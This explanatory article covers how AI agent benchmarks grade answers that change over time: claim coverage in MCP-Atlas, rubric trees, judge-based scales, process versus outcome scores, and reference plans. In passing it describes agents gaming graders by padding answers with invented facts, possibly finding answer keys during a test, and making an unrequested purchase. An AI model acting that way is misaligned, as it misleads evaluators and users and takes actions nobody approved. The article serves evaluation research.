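Even a freshly fetched key can differ from what the agent saw. Suppose an agent reads a share price of 100.0, and two minutes later the grader fetches a key of 100.6. The relative difference is |100.0 − 100.6| / 100.6, or about 0.60%. Whether the agent passes depends on the tolerance, as it does for an agent that never checks the price and gives an old one from memory:

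| Agent's answer | Difference from the key | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0, read two minutes earlier | 0.60% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 97.0, remembered from months ago | 3.58% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The 0.5% tolerance produces a false fail, and the 5% tolerance produces a false pass. The 1% tolerance grades both cases correctly, but only because the old price happens to be far enough away. If the agent had remembered a price of 100.2, it would have passed at all three tolerances, and only the trajectory would show that it never looked the price up.

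The tolerance should be larger than the usual movement between the agent's reading and the grader's, and smaller than the usual difference between an old value and a current one. A builder can estimate both by recording the value at several intervals. A share price's usual movement grows roughly with the square root of the delay, so fetching the answer key after 30 seconds instead of two minutes would roughly halve that movement. Slow-moving values, such as a city's population, may have no workable tolerance, because last year's figure is almost the same as today's.

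Reducing the time difference is generally better than widening the tolerance. If the service provides past prices, the grader can look up what the price was when the agent made its call and allow only for rounding. Otherwise, it can record the price throughout the run and accept any value within the range it observed. A builder can also run a reference plan alongside the agent, so both read the data at about the same time.

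Tolerance doesn't help when a small change leads to a different choice. One MCP-Universe task tells the agent to copy whichever of two GitHub repositories has fewer open issues. If the first has 50 and the second has 51, two new issues in the first after the agent has acted would reverse the correct choice. The grader needs the counts from when the agent made its choice, unless the task builder chooses repositories with very different counts.

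### How often the reference answers were wrong

An answer key can be wrong even when the data hasn't changed. Annotators who reviewed the 750 tasks in DynamicMCPBench's main evaluation judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that grading the final answer would wrongly penalize about one task in five, and cite this as a reason to grade effects instead.

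The finding is strong evidence against using unchecked model output as an answer key, but much weaker evidence against answer grading in general. Language models wrote the goals and carried out the reference runs on live servers, and were told to finish with a short summary once they had met the goal. An automatic check then tested whether each run had produced the required effects, which doesn't establish that everything in the summary was correct. GAIA's keys, by contrast, had to pass a check in which two other people attempted the questions independently.

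People's first drafts aren't necessarily more reliable than models'. About a third of GAIA's questions needed repair or removal, but that figure includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 21% in DynamicMCPBench. Independent checking probably matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

The estimate of one task in five is also too high for most agents, because a wrong key causes a false fail only when the agent's answer is right. If an agent is right on half the tasks, and equally often on those with wrong keys, strict matching would wrongly fail about 10% of its runs (0.21 × 0.5). Some wrong keys would instead cause false passes, when the agent makes the same mistake as the reference run. An answer that isn't fully correct may still be mostly right, and splitting it into claims could save the correct parts.

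The 79% is uncertain because annotators didn't always agree on whether a reference answer was correct. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.99 on whether a question was valid. The grader that checked effects also made errors, since annotators disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases. A builder who wants to use model-written answer keys could have two people independently answer a random sample of the questions, then check the whole set if many of the keys are wrong.

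## Scoring the factual claims in an answer

A grader that compares the whole answer with a stored key must accept or reject all of it, even when most of it is right. The alternative is to divide the correct answer into claims of one fact each, check each claim separately, and give credit for the ones the agent got right.

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues (2026) graded 1,000 tasks this way on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. They work at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company that runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark. Each task is a single request that needs 3 to 6 tool calls, usually on more than one server. The agent sees 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 plausible distractors, and the request doesn't name any tools. In about a third of the tasks, the right next call depends on an earlier result. For example, the agent may have to try another search engine if its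 first search finds too little.

### From claims to a pass or fail

A task has 4.7 claims on average. The grader works as follows:

1. An LLM judge receives one claim and the agent's final answer.
2. The judge marks the claim as fulfilled (1), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0).
3. After the judge has done this for every claim, a program averages the scores. The average is the task's coverage.
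4. The agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

For a task with *n* claims and scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

coverage = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Judging claims one at a time takes many calls to the judge model. Bandi and colleagues needed about 94,000 to grade the 20 models in the May 2026 version of the paper. Their main judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they compared it with two other judges, a model's pass rate varied by 3.2 points on average.

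The judge's instructions allow a numerical tolerance of 5%, so if a claim gives a price of $200, an answer between $190 and $210 counts as correct. A builder who uses this rule should restrict it to quantities, because a 5% tolerance on the year 2022 would accept answers that are off by up to about a century.

Bandi and colleagues report that writing each MCP-Atlas task took 4.6 expert hours, or about 4,600 hours for the whole set. That is more than twice the two hours per question for GAIA, although an MCP-Atlas task also includes a set of tools and a reference trajectory. For MCP-Universe, Luo and colleagues programmed a separate check for each kind of answer. Scoring claims avoids that work, but somebody still has to find the right answer and break it down into claims.

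### Reference trajectories explain failures

The reference trajectory is a sequence of tool calls that solves the task, stored with the evidence those calls returned. It doesn't affect the score, so an agent can solve the task in a different way. Repeating a call, changing the order of calls or recovering from an error doesn't lower the agent's score, as long as the final answer contains the claims. The agent can also pass after trying to call a tool it wasn't given.

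Bandi and colleagues use the trajectories to find out why an agent failed. When coverage is below 0.75, an LLM judge receives the reference trajectory, the agent's own trajectory, the final answer and the list of missed claims. It chooses the main cause from 11 types of failure. Four concern tool calls, such as choosing the wrong tool or repeating a call that has already failed. The other seven concern reasoning, such as reading the wrong field of a tool's result or stopping halfway. Bandi and colleagues instruct the judge not to penalize valid plans that differ from the reference trajectory.

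All 11 types are mistakes by the agent, and the judge has to choose one. If an agent fails because a reference claim is out of date, the judge has no correct option and will probably label the failure as a misread result or an invented fact. A builder who adopts this scheme should add a type for a wrong or outdated reference. The stored evidence would help a person confirm such cases, since it shows what the tools returned when the expert wrote the claims.

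### How the choice of claims affects the grade

One task comes from a user who is researching advertising. The user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on ad controls. The user also wants the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those started between 2015 and 2023. The campaign data is in Notion, an app for notes and databases. The task has five claims, and the table scores two possible answers, each of which leaves something out:

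| Claim | Did the user ask for it? | Answer without title and rate | Answer without localities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's title | No | 0 | 1 |
| The abstract | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% | No | 0 | 1 |
| The three start dates | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The three localities | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| **Coverage** | | **0.6 (fail)** | **0.8 (pass)** |

The grader fails the first answer, which contains everything the user asked for, and passes the second, which doesn't. Because every claim has the same weight, the grader can't distinguish omissions that matter from those that don't.

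The first answer could also pass if the judge is generous with partial credit. Its three dates imply that three campaigns tied, which is half of the third claim. It also shows that the paper exists, which is part of the first claim. The agent passes if the judge gives half credit for both, since coverage is then (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, but fails if the judge gives half credit for only one, which lowers coverage to 0.7.

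The score also depends on how finely the expert divides the answer. The claim about dates and the claim about localities each cover three campaigns. Splitting both by campaign would make nine claims in all, and the answer without the title and rate would then score 7/9, or 0.78, and pass without any half credit.

When the list of claims is short, each omission lowers the score more. EvalScope's *MCP-Atlas*, a version of the benchmark for that evaluation package, reproduces a task in which a user has built components for a web project. The user asks which version of a dependency (an outside package the code relies on) the shortest component requires. The three claims are the component's name, the package's name and the version number. An answer that gives only the version number, which is all the user requested, scores 1/3.

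Scoring claims about intermediate steps makes a lucky guess less likely to pass, and a user may well want to know which component the version number refers to. But a builder who includes these claims should ask for them in the request, give them less weight, or mark the requested facts as essential so that an answer can't pass without them.

Scale AI has published two graded answers to the advertising task. GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found the paper but then looked for the campaigns in the wrong place. It reported that the data wasn't there and scored 2/5. GPT-5, which scored 5/5, presented one campaign as the winner and mentioned the other two in a note at the end. Without that note it would probably have failed, because it would have received only half credit for the rate, the date and the locality, giving a coverage of 0.7. Failing it would seem fair even though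 the user asked about a single campaign, since someone who heard about only one would not know there was a tie.

### What happens when claims go out of date

The judge receives the claim and the answer but no current data. If the true value has changed since the expert wrote the claim, the judge will mark an agent wrong for reporting the new value and right for giving the old one from memory. This is an inference from the published judge prompt, not a measured result. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, the judge also receives the user's request, which the prompt in the paper omits, but the request wouldn't reveal the current value.

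Whether a stale claim changes the grade depends on the length of the list. The table gives the coverage of an answer that is entirely correct today, if the judge gives no credit for the stale claims:

| Claims in the list | One stale | Two stale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 (fail) | 0.33 (fail) |
| 4 | 0.75 (pass) | 0.50 (fail) |
| 5 | 0.80 (pass) | 0.60 (fail) |
| 8 | 0.88 (pass) | 0.75 (pass) |

In the Kubernetes example, the builder could write one claim for each of the five issues on Monday's list. Only three of those issues are still on Tuesday's list, so an agent that reports Tuesday's list correctly scores 3/5 and fails.

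When one of five claims is stale, an agent that gets the other four right has coverage of 0.8 and may still pass. If it gets even half of another claim wrong, coverage drops to 0.7 and it fails. Drift will therefore cause more failures among agents that make small mistakes than among agents that make none.

Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being stale, independently of the others. A perfect agent would fail 27% of tasks with three claims, where one stale claim is enough to cause a failure, but only 8% of tasks with five claims, where two are needed. With a 20% chance, the failure rates are 49% and 26%.

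Claims in the same task often go out of date together because they depend on the same fact. If the campaign database were live and a colleague corrected another campaign's engagement rate to 16%, the tie would be gone, and the three dates and localities would no longer be part of the correct answer. An agent that correctly reported the new winner could score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same scores GLM-4.5 got for failing to find the data.

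The 5% tolerance allows for small changes in numerical values. If a stored share price is $100 and the price is now $103, an agent that reports the current price still passes, but at $106 it fails. The tolerance doesn't help when names, titles or rankings change.

### How MCP-Atlas tries to avoid drift

Bandi and colleagues deal with drift mainly by choosing tasks it shouldn't affect. Their checklist for task writers requires a correct answer that does not change over time. One of Scale AI's examples asks for the prices at which Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google first sold shares to the public, and how far the lowest is below the highest. Those prices were set decades ago, but a source may restate them after a company splits its shares.

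The team loads fixed data into tools that store documents, files or databases. For example, the agent calls a real Notion server, but the advertising campaigns in it stay the same. The team also pins each server to a particular version and restarts it before every run.

Pinning a server keeps its code the same, but a search engine or weather service that the server contacts can still return different results. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that such services may change, and they plan to re-score models. Re-scoring will help only if someone first checks whether the claims are still correct, because grading against an outdated claim gives the same wrong grade every time. In an earlier version of the paper, they also planned to add checks written in code for some domains, including checks that fetch current data.

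MCP-Atlas is therefore good evidence that claim scoring works at scale on mostly stable data. It is much weaker evidence about questions with changing answers, because its writers had to avoid them. A builder who needs such questions could keep the wording of each claim and fill in the value at grading time. For the Kubernetes task, a claim might read "the list includes [title], with its link", and a fresh search would supply the five titles. The agent with Tuesday's list would then score 5/5 if the search ran soon enough after the agent finished.

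### False additions, wrong claims and actions

Coverage measures how many of the required facts are in the answer, but it doesn't account for anything else in it. An agent could report all five advertising claims correctly, add an invented budget for each campaign, and still score 1. The diagnosis includes a category for invented facts, but it wouldn't catch these budgets because it runs only on tasks with coverage below 0.75.

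This gives agents an incentive to write long answers. An extra fact can match a claim and raise the score, and a false one usually doesn't lower it. Bandi and colleagues designed the method to ignore verbosity and style. It probably does so better than a single overall rating would, but it can't fully ignore length while only omissions lose points. A second check could list the statements in the answer and look for support for each in the agent's tool results. The builder could then report the share of unsupported statements beside coverage, though this would require more judge calls.

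The claims themselves can be wrong. In MCP-Atlas, experts review each draft for correctness and solvability, a second group checks that the wording is natural, and an LLM checks the claims against the reference trajectory. These steps should remove many errors, but experts can still make mistakes. University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes an experiment in which specialists with doctoral-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Without assistance, they were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers.

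That task was harder than most of the checking in MCP-Atlas, where the reviewer can compare a claim with a stored tool result, so the error rate there is probably much lower. Errors in the claims matter more as agents improve, though. If 4% of the tasks had claim lists that no correct answer could satisfy, those tasks would account for about 7% of the failures of an agent that passes 45% of tasks, but a third of the failures of one that passes 88%. A builder can look for such tasks by reviewing the ones that every strong agent fails.

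Scoring the claims in an answer also doesn't show whether the agent did what it reported. If an agent says it saved the Kubernetes list to a file, the judge can't tell from the answer whether it did. This hardly matters in MCP-Atlas, whose original design excludes tasks that create records, send messages or modify files, but claim scoring alone isn't enough to grade many everyday requests.

### Pass rates and the choice of threshold

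Scores on MCP-Atlas have risen quickly. When Scale AI introduced the benchmark in September 2025, GPT-5 passed 44.5% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 62.3%. In the May 2026 paper, Meta's Muse Spark led with 82.2%. Its successor, Muse Spark 1.1 (covered in *Meta Sparks A Price War*, July 2026), has since reached 88.1% on Scale AI's leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 has 87.2%, but each score has a margin of error of about two points, so either model could be ahead.

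Part of the rise comes from a change in the test. In April 2026 Scale AI introduced a new judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls, and then re-scored every model on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 62.3% to 69.8% and Gemini 3 Pro from 54.1% to 70.3%, which turned an eight-point lead for Claude into a half-point lead for Gemini. Scores from before and after April 2026 are not comparable, and because Scale AI made the changes together, the scores don't show how much each one contributed.

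The pass threshold is another choice that affects the results. Bandi and colleagues originally chose 0.75 as the point where an answer covers the core of a request. They also report the share of tasks that each model would pass at two other thresholds:

| Model | Coverage of at least 0.50 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 78.2% | 61.8% |
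| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 75.3% | 56.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% | 40.2% | 27.1% |

The overall ranking barely changes between the two lower thresholds, with a rank correlation of 0.965 (1 would mean an identical order). Comparisons between models with close scores are less stable. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Muse Spark at 0.50 but almost 15 points behind at 0.90, so GPT-5.5 more often produces answers that are largely right but incomplete. The strict threshold is more informative for a user who needs every part of an answer. Publishing the individual claim scores would let readers choose their own threshold.

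### The gap between public and private tasks

Scale AI has published 500 of the tasks and keeps the other 500 private, so that developers can't train on them. The leaderboard page gives 20 models' scores on all the tasks and on the public half. Since the halves are the same size, the private score is twice the overall score minus the public score:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks (calculated) | Gap in points |
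|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.4% | 82.0% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 71.2% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 64.8% | −0.8 |
| o3 Pro | 48.8% | 40.2% | 8.6 |

Nineteen of the 20 models scored higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, and the average gap across all 20 was 5.6 points. Training on the public tasks can't fully explain this, because o3 Pro has one of the largest gaps and OpenAI released it in June 2025, months before Scale AI published any of the tasks. An agent with a search tool could in principle have found the published claims during the test. A simpler explanation is that the private tasks are somewhat harder. All the models attempted the same two sets of tasks, so a small difference in difficulty would give nearly all of them a gap in the same direction.

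The gap varies between models, and training on the public tasks could still explain some of that variation. But with 500 tasks in each half, a difference of five or six points for a single model could be due to chance.

The gap is large enough to mislead a team that tests its own agent on the public tasks and compares the result with the main leaderboard. An agent as good as GPT-5.5 would appear four points better. A fairer comparison uses the leaderboard's public-task scores and the same tasks. EvalScope's version lists only 89 tasks and by default skips any whose servers are not running, and EvalScope does not claim that its results are equivalent to the leaderboard's. On 89 tasks, a pass rate of 70% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, which is larger than the difference between many neighbouring models in the ranking.

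## Scoring against a rubric of written criteria

A list of claims works only if somebody knows in advance which facts belong in a correct answer. For many everyday requests nobody does, because many different results would satisfy the user. For example, one request in EverydayBench, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is for a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Many bags might qualify, and the set can change when a shop changes a price. A rubric states the criteria the bag must meet, so the agent can choose any bag that meets them.

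Suppose the agent recommends a bag that costs $68, and the shop raises the price to $72 before grading. A stored answer of $68 is now wrong, but the criterion "the price is under $75 on the cited page" is still met. If the price rises to $80, the bag no longer meets the criterion. This helps explain why delayed grading lowered the EverydayBench scores.

Somebody still has to decide how to check each criterion and how to combine the results, and three benchmarks do this very differently.

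### The same scales for every task

The most general design is that of Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, which has 104 tasks on 28 live MCP servers. A language model generated the tasks and rewrote them as conversational requests without tool names. In one of them, the user wants a week-long hiking and camping loop from Denver, with drive times, park alerts, campsites and the chance of rain each day. There is no stored itinerary to compare with. An LLM judge scores the result on the same six scales, each from 1 to 10, that it uses for every other task:

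| Area | Scales |
|---|---|
| Task completion | How far the agent met the request; how well tool results support the answer |
| Tool use | Whether the agent chose suitable tools; whether it gave them the right arguments |
| Planning | Whether it respected dependencies between calls; whether it avoided waste and ran calls in parallel |

The judge receives the request, the agent's answer, a summary of the trajectory and the list of available tools. It also receives a more detailed version of the task and an analysis of how the tools depend on one another, neither of which the agent saw.

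A judge's scores can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the scales. Wang and colleagues therefore run the judge five times, shuffle the order each time, and average the scores. In a test with 50 tasks and three judge models, this reduced the variation between judges from 16.8% of the mean score to 15.1%. The gain is modest, and averaging removes only errors that differ from run to run, so it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as one toward polished prose.

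An agent's overall score can be well above its score for meeting the request. The published figures match an equal average of four parts, which are the three areas in the table and a rule-based check of whether the agent's calls name real tools, have valid arguments and run without errors. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the 20 models tested in 2025, scored 0.26 for meeting the request but 0.43 overall, and more than half of the overall score came from well-formed calls. GPT-5, the strongest, scored 0.68 for meeting the request and 0.75 overall. The task-completion scores alone are a better measure of whether users got what they asked for.

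### Trees of yes-or-no checks

*Mind2Web 2* has a separate rubric for each task. The designers couldn't know which products or hotels an agent would find, but they knew what a good answer must contain, and checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Each rubric is a tree with yes-or-no checks at the ends of its branches, and the results combine upwards into one score for the task. The rubrics average 34 checks per task, and the largest has 357.

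Some checks are critical, which means that a failure sets the whole branch to zero. For a branch *v*, the score *s*(*v*) is:

- 0 if any critical item under it scores less than 1
- the average score of its non-critical items, if every critical item scores 1
- 1 if every critical item scores 1 and there are no non-critical items

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, so an agent that overspends scores 0 even if all five pieces are perfect. An agent that stays within the budget and gets four of the five pieces right scores 0.8, because the pieces themselves are not critical. The checks on each piece are all critical, so a wardrobe that fails one requirement earns nothing. The designers reason that an item that meets only some of the requirements is usually no use to the user.

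Other branches are sequential, so if one step fails, the grader skips the later ones. For example, if the user wants a certain paper and its first author's email address, and the agent finds the wrong paper, the grader doesn't check the email address.

Because the tree gives partial credit, the benchmark uses two main measures: the average score and the share of tasks with a perfect score. OpenAI's Deep Research, the best agent in the 2025 tests, averaged 0.54 but got a perfect score on only 28% of tasks.

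The grader checks a fact with two language-model calls. The first extracts the item, the price and the link from the answer. The second receives the text and a screenshot of the linked page and decides whether the page supports the statement. This check has to be critical when it is reasonable to expect a source, so a correct price without a source earns no credit. The team saves copies of the cited pages before grading begins so that later price changes don't affect the agent's score.

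The tasks and grading scripts took at least 1,000 hours to produce, or nearly eight hours per task, even though a language model drafted the scripts. People then reviewed each script and tried it on real answers from several agents.

Checking cited pages also limits which tasks a builder can use. A page can show that a wardrobe costs $150, but not that no shop sells a cheaper one. *Mind2Web 2* therefore avoided words like "cheapest" and "list all" in its tasks unless the result could be checked against a known set of pages or a fixed answer. It also excluded values that change very quickly, such as exchange rates. In the Kubernetes task, the pages of the five issues can likewise show that each one is open and has the right title, but only a fresh search, sorted by date, can show that no newer issue is missing.

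### A different check for each kind of criterion

An EverydayBench task has 7.6 criteria on average, and Huang and colleagues send each one to whichever of three checks suits it. In one task, the agent searches public listings for a studio to rent and recommends one to three properties:

| Criterion | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| The monthly cost adds up and is within the limit | A deterministic test, which is code that always gives the same result for the same input |
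| The rent and the move-in date are correct | A comparison with the live listing page that the agent cites |
| The recommendation weighs the trade-offs sensibly | An LLM judge's score from 1 to 5 |

The benchmark's writers group the criteria into about four components per task, matching the parts of the work the user asked for. For each component they describe what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. The judge reads the agent's work together with the findings from the code and the page checks, then scores every component. A program takes the weighted average of these scores and divides it by 5 to get a percentage.

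With four equally weighted components, the pass rule (at least 85% overall and no component below 3) works like this:

| Component scores | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 4 | 85% | Pass |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | Fail, because the overall score is too low |
| 5, 5, 5, 2 | 85% | Fail, because one component is below 3 |

The minimum of 3 rarely matters, since a run with one weak component needs nearly perfect scores elsewhere to reach 85%. Removing the minimum would have changed the result of only 5 of the 1,463 runs in the main ranking. The 85% cutoff matters far more. Lowering it to 75% would have raised the pass rate from 31.72% to 53.86%, although the ranking of the agents would have been much the same.

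The code and the page checks can't fail a task by themselves. The judge sees their results and may decide that a problem is minor. Huang and colleagues chose this because an isolated finding, such as a page that won't load, may matter little to the work as a whole. But a task could also pass with an $80 bag if the judge was lenient about the budget. For a firm limit like a budget, a critical check like those in *Mind2Web 2* seems safer.

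### Do rubrics reward style?

Yin and colleagues object to rubrics without a verifiable answer, and Bandi and colleagues are concerned about style. These problems are connected, because a judge with nothing to check an answer against may go by how convincing the answer looks. An itinerary that includes an invented campsite, with a price and opening hours, can look better than one with a note that the agent found no campsite.

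Of the three designs, MCP-Bench is the most vulnerable to grading errors. Its judge receives a summary of the tool results, so it can detect when the agent names a campsite that appears in none of them. It has much less evidence to work with when the agent has overlooked a closer park or when the summary omits a relevant detail.

The yes-or-no checks in *Mind2Web 2* address most of the objection because the grader compares each fact with a page instead of scoring an overall impression. Long answers didn't score especially well there either. Gemini Deep Research averaged 3,357 words and scored 0.45, while OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 559 words and scored 0.54. Comparing two different agents doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that length alone did little to raise scores.

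EverydayBench still has a judge who gives scores from 1 to 5, and Huang and colleagues tested how much the other checks help. They put 472 errors into finished work by swapping citations, altering values such as prices, and changing names. Three versions of the grader then looked for them:

| Grader | Altered values caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| One general prompt for every task | 74.2% | 80.7% |
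| The task's own rubric, without separate checks | 67.5% | 83.1% |
| The task's own rubric, with code and page checks | 85.8% | 90.7% |

The task's own rubric didn't help the judge detect an altered price, but detection improved when separate checks were added. The full grader wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered items (11.7%). There is no false-alarm rate for the simpler graders, so part of the full grader's advantage may come from flagging more items in general, whether or not they were altered.

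The full grader was also more consistent and stricter. Huang and colleagues graded 50 runs five times with each version, and the typical spread between gradings of the same run was 1.4 points for the full grader, 2.6 for the rubric alone and 4.5 for the general prompt. The full grader gave these runs a mean score of 50 points, compared with 67 for the rubric alone and 61 for the general prompt.

One weakness of page checks is that the agent chooses the pages. *Mind2Web 2* assumes that cited pages are accurate and accepts a statement if one of them supports it, even if another contradicts it, so a false statement can pass. A trusted tool or an official source is a better reference than a page the agent picked, when it can supply the value.

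### Common mistakes in writing rubrics

A rubric can also be wrong, and grading carefully against it won't fix the error. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from building the Universal Verifier, a grader for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. A language model writes a rubric for the task. The grader then rates each screenshot of the run for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. The team credits better rubrics with a large share of the grader's improvement during development.

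One common mistake was including criteria the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs on Spotify by any of the performers. An early rubric gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. A revised rubric without those criteria gave it 5 of 6, and it passed.

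This seems to conflict with EverydayBench, whose writers deliberately include unstated needs that a user would expect the agent to recognize. For example, one user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays, and wants a quick check of the market. The rubric gives credit for checking whether local rules allow such rentals, although the user didn't mention them.

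The two positions are compatible if the builder asks whether the result would still be useful without the item. A list of songs is useful without ticket prices, but a market analysis is of little use if the rental is illegal. It also matters who chooses the criteria. At least three people agreed on every EverydayBench criterion, but a language model added the ticket prices without anyone's approval.

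Whether a rubric includes implied requirements has a large effect on scores. Among four of the strongest configurations in EverydayBench, missed implicit needs accounted for 29% of deductions (16.5 of every 57.3). Scoring stated and implied requirements separately would show readers how well an agent met each.

Another mistake is to count one error several times. Suppose a user wants a hotel room for Friday and the agent searches for Saturday. The rubric has five criteria worth one point each: the city, the date, availability, the price and the address. Availability and price both depend on the date, so a grader could penalize the wrong date once or three times:

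| Criterion | Error counted once | Error counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Right city | 1 | 1 |
| Right date | 0 | 0 |
| Availability checked | 1 | 0 |
| Price reported | 1 | 0 |
| Address reported | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **4/5 = 0.8** | **2/5 = 0.4** |

The same wrong date lowers the score by 0.2 in one column and 0.6 in the other. To avoid this, the Universal Verifier judges each step by the information the agent had at that point. In one run, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys has the longest last name. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. If the date matters more than the address, the builder can explicitly assign it more points.

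In the sequential branches of *Mind2Web 2*, by contrast, an early failure loses the agent credit for everything that depends on it. That makes sense for grading the result, because the email address of the wrong author is worthless to the user, but less sense for grading how well the agent worked.

Rosset and colleagues also found that a rubric shouldn't come from a model that has already seen the run. At first, they used a single model call to write the rubric and score the agent. The model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met, or to base them on what the agent had done instead of what the user wanted. Now one call writes the rubric from the task alone, and the scoring comes later.

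A rubric cannot anticipate every problem. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, put the sensor in the shopping cart. The Universal Verifier therefore separately checks the finished run for unrequested actions with real consequences, and can penalize them.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

An agent can do everything right and still fail to complete the task, for example because a shop requires a login that the agent doesn't have. A single score would either credit the agent for a purchase that never happened or penalize it for lacking the login. Rosset and colleagues instead give two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the work, and the outcome score records, as a yes or no, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

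If *e*ᵢ is the number of points earned on criterion *i* and *m*ᵢ is the maximum, the process score is

process score = Σ *e*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ

where both sums cover only the criteria that apply to the run. One user wants to know what a window seat costs on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates, or to hear that there are no flights. The rubric has 2 points for running the search, 7 for checking whether direct flights exist and 4 for reporting the seat price. Flights did exist, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77.

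If there had been no flights, the seat price would have dropped out of both sums. An agent that searched properly and reported the lack of flights would then have scored 9/9. If the price had stayed in the rubric, the same agent would have scored 9/13, or 0.69, because it didn't report a price that didn't exist.

The outcome score depends on the user's main purpose. It allows small inaccuracies, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not invented facts or unrequested purchases. The table shows how the two scores treat some common cases:

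| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met a login wall or an out-of-stock item and reported it clearly | Success | Failure |
| The agent got past the obstacle by using another source and delivered a correct result | Success | Success |
| The agent chose the wrong product or date | Loses points | Failure, if it affects the user's goal |
| The agent used a sound method but miscalculated the answer | Loses points | Failure |
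| The agent bought or added something the user didn't want | Loses points | Failure |

The two scores differ considerably in practice. Rosset and colleagues graded two agents on three sets of web tasks, with a process score of at least 0.8 counting as a success:

| Task set | Agent | Process success | Outcome success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 79.4% | 71.0% |
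| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 63.5% | 39.9% |

Process success is 8 to 24 points higher. Websites that blocked the agent probably explain only part of the gap, because the 0.8 threshold also passes some agents that made a mistake. For example, the hotel agent with the wrong date would pass with exactly 0.8 if the grader counted its error once, even though the user would have no room for Friday.

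### Blocked pages and sold-out items

When a website blocks an agent, the agent should keep its full process score if it properly completed the steps it could and told the user what stopped it. Rosset and colleagues deduct points if the agent gave up after one failed attempt or switched to another site or product without telling the user.

A sold-out item works the same way, except that the wording of the request can change the outcome. If the user asked for one particular jacket and the shop has none left, an agent that reports this succeeds on process but fails on outcome. If the user asked for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are unavailable, an agent completes the task by buying ordinary ones when the organic ones are sold out. WebTailBench also uses such fallbacks, which avoid many arguments about sold-out items.

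If the jacket sells out between two agents' runs, the later agent's outcome score will be lower even if it performs just as well. Its process score shouldn't change much, so a large drop in outcome success with steady process success suggests that the drop came from changes to the websites rather than from worse agents.

Many websites block automated visits, so a page that opened for the agent sometimes won't open for the grader. This doesn't show whether the agent's statement is true, and Huang and colleagues mark such a statement as unverified instead of false. The grader in *Mind2Web 2* treats an inaccessible page as failing to support the statement. That rule would be harsh by itself, but people first open the blocked pages by hand and replace the faulty copies. The simplest safeguard is to save each page when the agent visits it, so that the grader can use the same evidence the agent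 had, including the price and stock level at that moment.

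## Running a reference plan at the same time as the agent

For requests with one right answer that keeps changing, LiveMCP-101 (Yin and colleagues) stores the steps that lead to the answer instead of the answer. A reference agent follows those steps at the same time as the agent under test works from the request alone, and a judge compares the two results.

### From a request to a checked plan

The team built its 101 tasks in the following order:

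1. GPT-4.1 picked subject areas from a pool of 41 MCP servers with 260 tools.
2. OpenAI's o3 model wrote requests for those areas, using the tools' names, descriptions and parameters.
3. The team revised the requests, partly by hand and partly with a language model, until the tools could solve them and the results were easy to verify. This left 30 easy, 30 medium and 41 hard tasks.
4. o3 drafted a plan for each request.
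5. The reference agent tried the plan, and the team used its trajectory and output to correct errors in logic, tool choice, parameters and data processing.
6. The team ran each task several times, and a person checked that the result was correct.

Revising the plans took about 120 hours of work by people with doctoral-level training, or 70 minutes per task, not counting the time spent writing the requests.

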